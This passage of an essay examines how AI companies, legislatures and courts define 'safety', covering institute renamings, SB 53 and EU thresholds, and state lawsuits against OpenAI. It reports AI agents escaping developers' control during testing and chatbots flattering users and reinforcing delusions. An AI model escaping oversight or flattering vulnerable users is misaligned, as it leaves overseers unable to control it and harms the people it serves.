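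A more useful record would give the number of test runs or conversations a company searched and the number of incidents it found. For each incident, it would give the date staff first noticed it, the policy that applied then, and the harm. Someone outside the company would need to classify the incidents, so that what the public sees would not depend on whether the company calls an incident "security" or "misalignment". METR may be able to supply some of this for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and allows employees to share confidential information.

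For vulnerable users, the best test would compare the periods before and after a company widens its definition. OpenAI could have measured poor replies about delusions for several months before and after it added the new tests, and done the same for a subject whose tests did not change. If poor replies fell by 60% on delusions and by 20% on the other subject, there would be 40 poor replies about delusions for every 100 before, compared with the 80 expected without the new tests. The wider definition would then have roughly halved the problem.

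Even then, the company would be counting bad replies, not injuries. To count injuries, researchers would need users' permission to compare their conversations with their medical records, and a similar group of people who don't use chatbots. Without that group, they could not tell how many of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have been just as ill without the app.

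## What governments and courts take safety to mean

A court can order a company to hand over records that the company would never publish, and it doesn't have to judge them by the company's definition of safety. The definition it uses depends on the law. New laws on frontier models define danger about as narrowly as the developers do. Older laws on advertising and defective products come closer to the ordinary meaning of safety, and ten American states used such laws to sue OpenAI between June and November 2026.

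### The renamed institutes

For its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harm from AI. The definition covered deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether it affected one person or the whole world. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit named fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address. The summit's agenda was much narrower than the government's definition and dealt mostly with frontier models, misuse and loss of control.

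In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's stated reason was that protecting people from crime and national security threats would give them the confidence to adopt AI, which would help the economy grow. The institute would study weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit therefore still included the pathogen case but not the lending case.

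The American government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre would study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American systems with foreign ones, and resist burdensome rules abroad. *Wired* had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias".

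Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the British government for cutting bias from the remit. Before the American change, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quoted Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer. He warned against sorting problems too neatly into "bias" and "content", and worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. But he thought the new names might change little, because governments' earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway".

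He had a point, since neither institute could block a release under either name. The governments changed which problems their scientists study and can warn ministers about. That change hurts the borrower in the lending case, but less than losing a legal right would.

### The thresholds in law

The legal definitions below set limits on cause as well as on severity.

| Law | How much harm | What has to cause it |
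|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user |
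| New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, "critical harm" | death or serious injury of "100 or more people", or at least $1 billion in damage | one of the same four kinds of weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | "significant impact on the Union market", with no number of deaths | a powerful general-purpose model's reach, or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

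If a hospital's AI system misread a unit and 60 patients died overnight, the deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold. The harm would still fall outside the law's definition, because nobody made a weapon and the model neither committed a crime nor escaped anyone's control. If a chatbot's bad advice killed 200 people one at a time over a year, the deaths would also fail the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

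California's threshold of 50 people and New York's original threshold of 100 are political bargains about which risks deserve special rules, not numbers derived from the nature of pandemics or cyberattacks. Starr wanted elected representatives to make roughly this kind of decision. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The thresholds don't imply that 49 deaths are tolerable, but a company could easily give that impression by calling a model that meets them "safe".

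SB 53 sets a much lower cut-off for some reports to the state. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes even one death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt in the agent case, so this rule probably wouldn't have required a report even if the model had met the law's computing threshold.

The Californian law also requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Midas Project relied on these duties when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework. But the law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company has a better defence if its framework is ambiguous. A misleading statement about how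 a chatbot affects depressed teenagers wouldn't normally violate this part of the law.

### Europe's longer list

The EU AI Act aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Because the Act lists safety separately from fundamental rights, it can cover unfair loans under fundamental rights without stretching the word "safety". Yudkowsky asked for something similar when he wanted separate names for separate problems, though the EU put them all in one law.

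The EU AI Act classes software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The law therefore protects borrowers better than any developer's framework does. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements until as late as December 2027.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A chatbot that worsened psychosis in thousands of users could arguably count as a systemic risk, because it would affect public health on a large scale. However, the code of practice that developers can follow to comply names only four risks that they must always address: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers have to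 identify any others themselves. In practice, then, a very broad legal term produces a list much like the one in OpenAI's legal framework.

The Act is less clear about harm during testing. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't apply to the companies' escaped agents, because the models were unreleased and the companies were testing them.

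Two other passages suggest that the exemption may not apply. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks from "development" as well as from use. Neither passage is conclusive. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and the companies meant their models to stay inside one. The duty about development may only bind a company once it has put the model on the market. Still, it would be odd for a law to require a developer to manage the risks of development and then exempt nearly all of it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which might eventually settle whether the exemption applies.

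### A "morally binding" accord

In the United States, the federal government has so far preferred promises. On 4 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), officials met AI companies to discuss letting the government review frontier models before launch. The agreement that followed on 29 September relies on the companies and outside auditors instead. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks them to

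- monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned
- give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems
- let outsiders assess these controls
- have an independent committee of the board review progress reports.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

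The accord responds to the agent case, and in it safety means something close to human control. The previous administration's list of risks was wider. Under the heading "Safety", the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) asked companies to test for misuse, dangers to national security and societal risks, including bias and discrimination. But the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best one the company had already produced. A cheaper model could therefore fall outside them, just as GPT-4.1 fell outside OpenAI's promise of a system card. The 2023 document also contained little about agents that break out of a company's own tests. The accord thus covers fewer kinds of harm but applies at an earlier stage of development.

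A voluntary promise about AI safety may be more binding than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has for years treated companies that break their published privacy promises as having deceived their customers, and it could treat broken AI safety promises the same way. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

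### What a reasonable consumer understands by "safe"

Florida's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices is typical. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. The FTC's 1983 policy also requires the statement to be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do.

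Under the FTC's policy, the meaning a company privately intended mostly doesn't matter. If reasonable people could take a statement in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, even if only a significant minority would understand it that way. If the seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how that group would understand it.

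Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as "safe for teenagers" and means that it blocks sexual content and advice on weapons. In a survey of 400 parents, 120 say the phrase means that the chatbot won't encourage a child to self-harm, even after weeks of conversation. If the chatbot sometimes does encourage self-harm, the company has probably misled 30% of its audience. The company could point to a framework on its website that defines safety as preventing mass casualties, but few parents will have read it, and the FTC's policy is that fine print doesn't usually correct a misleading headline.

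The company's best defence is that the statement was too vague for anyone to rely on. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world is an example. "Safety is at the heart of what we do" might well be puffery, but "We test every model for signs that it encourages self-harm" is not, because it is either true or false. Companies therefore face less legal risk if they talk about safety vaguely than if they make specific promises, whereas the case for narrow frameworks depends on the opposite incentive. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish specific commitments about catastrophic risk.

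Consumer law also bans *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company could break this rule even if it described its chatbot accurately.

None of this helps the borrower in the lending case much, since she probably never used the model or saw an advertisement for it. American law protects her through rules on discrimination rather than safety. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination in lending since 1974, and it applies whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

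### When a product is defective

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof that anyone was careless. American courts treat a product as defective if it differs from its intended design, if the design itself is too dangerous, or if the maker failed to give an adequate warning.

Courts use two main tests to judge a product's design. Under one, which Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed in a 2015 asbestos case, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This is nearly the ordinary sense of safety. The other test, which is closer to Guide 51, is whether the maker could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. California lets injured people use either test.

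In the conversation case, a jury applying the first test would ask whether an ordinary user expects a chatbot to agree with a delusion for weeks. Under the second, the user's lawyers would have to describe a better design, such as a version that detects the pattern and suggests seeing a doctor. OpenAI's later improvements suggest that such a design was possible. But courts often don't accept a later repair as proof of an earlier defect, so that companies aren't punished for fixing their products.

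All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies this in its answer to three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company also argues that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot.

Earlier cases give it some support. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard a claim from two people who needed liver transplants after picking and eating wild mushrooms with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court decided that the publisher wasn't liable under product law, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished the book from navigation charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like a compass.

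ChatGPT answers questions like an encyclopedia, but it also remembers the user, adapts to them and carries on the conversation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction seems right, because it would let a court examine ChatGPT's memory feature or its tendency to flatter without making OpenAI responsible for every dangerous fact a user can find.

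OpenAI's opponents also have to address the First Amendment. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the Florida State shooting argues that the amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. Even if a court decides that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment doesn't cover false advertising or other misleading commercial claims.

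### Florida and the meaning of "safe"

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. Its ten claims include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and breaches of consumer law, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe and had undergone adequate safety testing, and that it failed to warn people about the chatbot's dangers. The harms it lists cover safety in about the widest ordinary sense, from mass shootings and suicides to addiction, weaker critical thinking and the public humiliation of professionals who trusted the chatbot's answers.

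Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's definition of safety as an example of marketing: "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This could be the most important quotation in the complaint, because the published definition covers every negative effect of AI, while OpenAI uses a narrower one in the framework that can delay a release. If OpenAI had always told the public that "safety" meant preventing mass casualties, it could at least argue that people knew what it meant. In Haslanger's terms, Florida wants to hold the company to its manifest concept. OpenAI's best reply is that by "mitigating" it promised an effort, not a result. A judge might also call the sentence puffery because it is so abstract.

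Florida's more specific evidence is advertisements that presented ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers and helpful with health care. The state says the ads didn't mention that the chatbot can be wrong. Some of its other evidence is more about reliability than safety, including a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news. A wrong answer about an election is a defect of some kind, but a court might reasonably hesitate to call it dangerous.

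Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $100 million.

Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that the case went to a federal court, which sent it back to state court in September. On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, keep minors off the product and block new models that lack independent guardrails. Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such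 limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This argument is better as rhetoric than as law, because calling for rules that bind every developer is not quite the same as requesting an order against one of them.

### Eight more states, and California

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). In its announcement, Arizona accuses the company of deceiving people "about the safety of ChatGPT". The states allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms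 Teens*, 2026). The same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, but 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against that company. Seven of the eight states' attorneys general are Republicans, which suggests that support for a broad meaning of safety is not limited to the left.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. The company accepts that protecting teenagers is part of safety, so its reply doesn't rely on a narrow definition. Having better protections than competitors is relevant to whether OpenAI was careless, but it doesn't rebut a claim that the company's advertisements promised more than the product delivered.

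California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after a formal investigation and a subpoena. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information and redacted messages. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control with constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

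California's accusation differs from Florida's, which is that the word "safe" led people to expect more than they got. California says that OpenAI made untrue factual claims about its safeguards, which would be a broken promise whatever "safety" means. Puffery is a weak defence to a claim about monitoring, because whether anyone was watching the agents is a question of fact.

SB 53, which California passed specifically for frontier AI, didn't cover the incident, so the state based its complaint on its much older and broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something a whole community has a right to. California argues that people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's "unsafe experiments". If the court agrees, OpenAI would owe duties to people who have never used its products, and its own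 definition of safety would hardly matter.

### The federal inquiries

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency began the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The company had already warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball.

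A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, and the FTC hasn't announced a complaint against either company. If it brings one against Anthropic, the company could point to the limits it states in its framework and its constitution for Claude, but that would be a weak defense if the complaint is about a sales pitch that left those limits out.

| Action | Main legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
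|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | back in state court, with a request for a temporary injunction |
| Eight states against OpenAI | state consumer protection laws | filed in eight state courts |
| California against OpenAI | unfair competition, public nuisance | filed in San Francisco |
| FTC inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | unfair or deceptive practices | under investigation, with no complaint announced |

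### Rulings that would settle the question

No court has yet decided whether a company can defend itself with its own definition of safety. The most direct test would be a decision in Florida or one of the eight other states on what a reasonable person understands by "safe". If a judge dismisses the claims about OpenAI's general assurances as puffery, companies could keep using the word loosely while defining it narrowly elsewhere. If the claims proceed, a jury could hear evidence about what parents and other users thought the company was promising. OpenAI's definition would fail as a defence if the court then found that the company had misled people despite its published framework.

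A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would matter almost as much, at least in Florida, because courts there would then judge its design by what an ordinary consumer expects. That ruling could come first in the private suits over the Florida State shooting. It would bind only some courts until an appeals court or a state supreme court confirmed it.

A decision on Florida's request for a temporary injunction would probably come sooner than a final ruling but settle less, because the judge would only be predicting who will win. Even so, a judge who ordered OpenAI not to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety would have to give the company some idea of what it may call safe.

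The parties could also settle before any of this happens. OpenAI could then pay a large sum and change its advertisements without any court deciding what "safe" means. Character.AI and the family that had sued it settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective. The FTC also ends many of its cases with an agreed order in which the company admits nothing.
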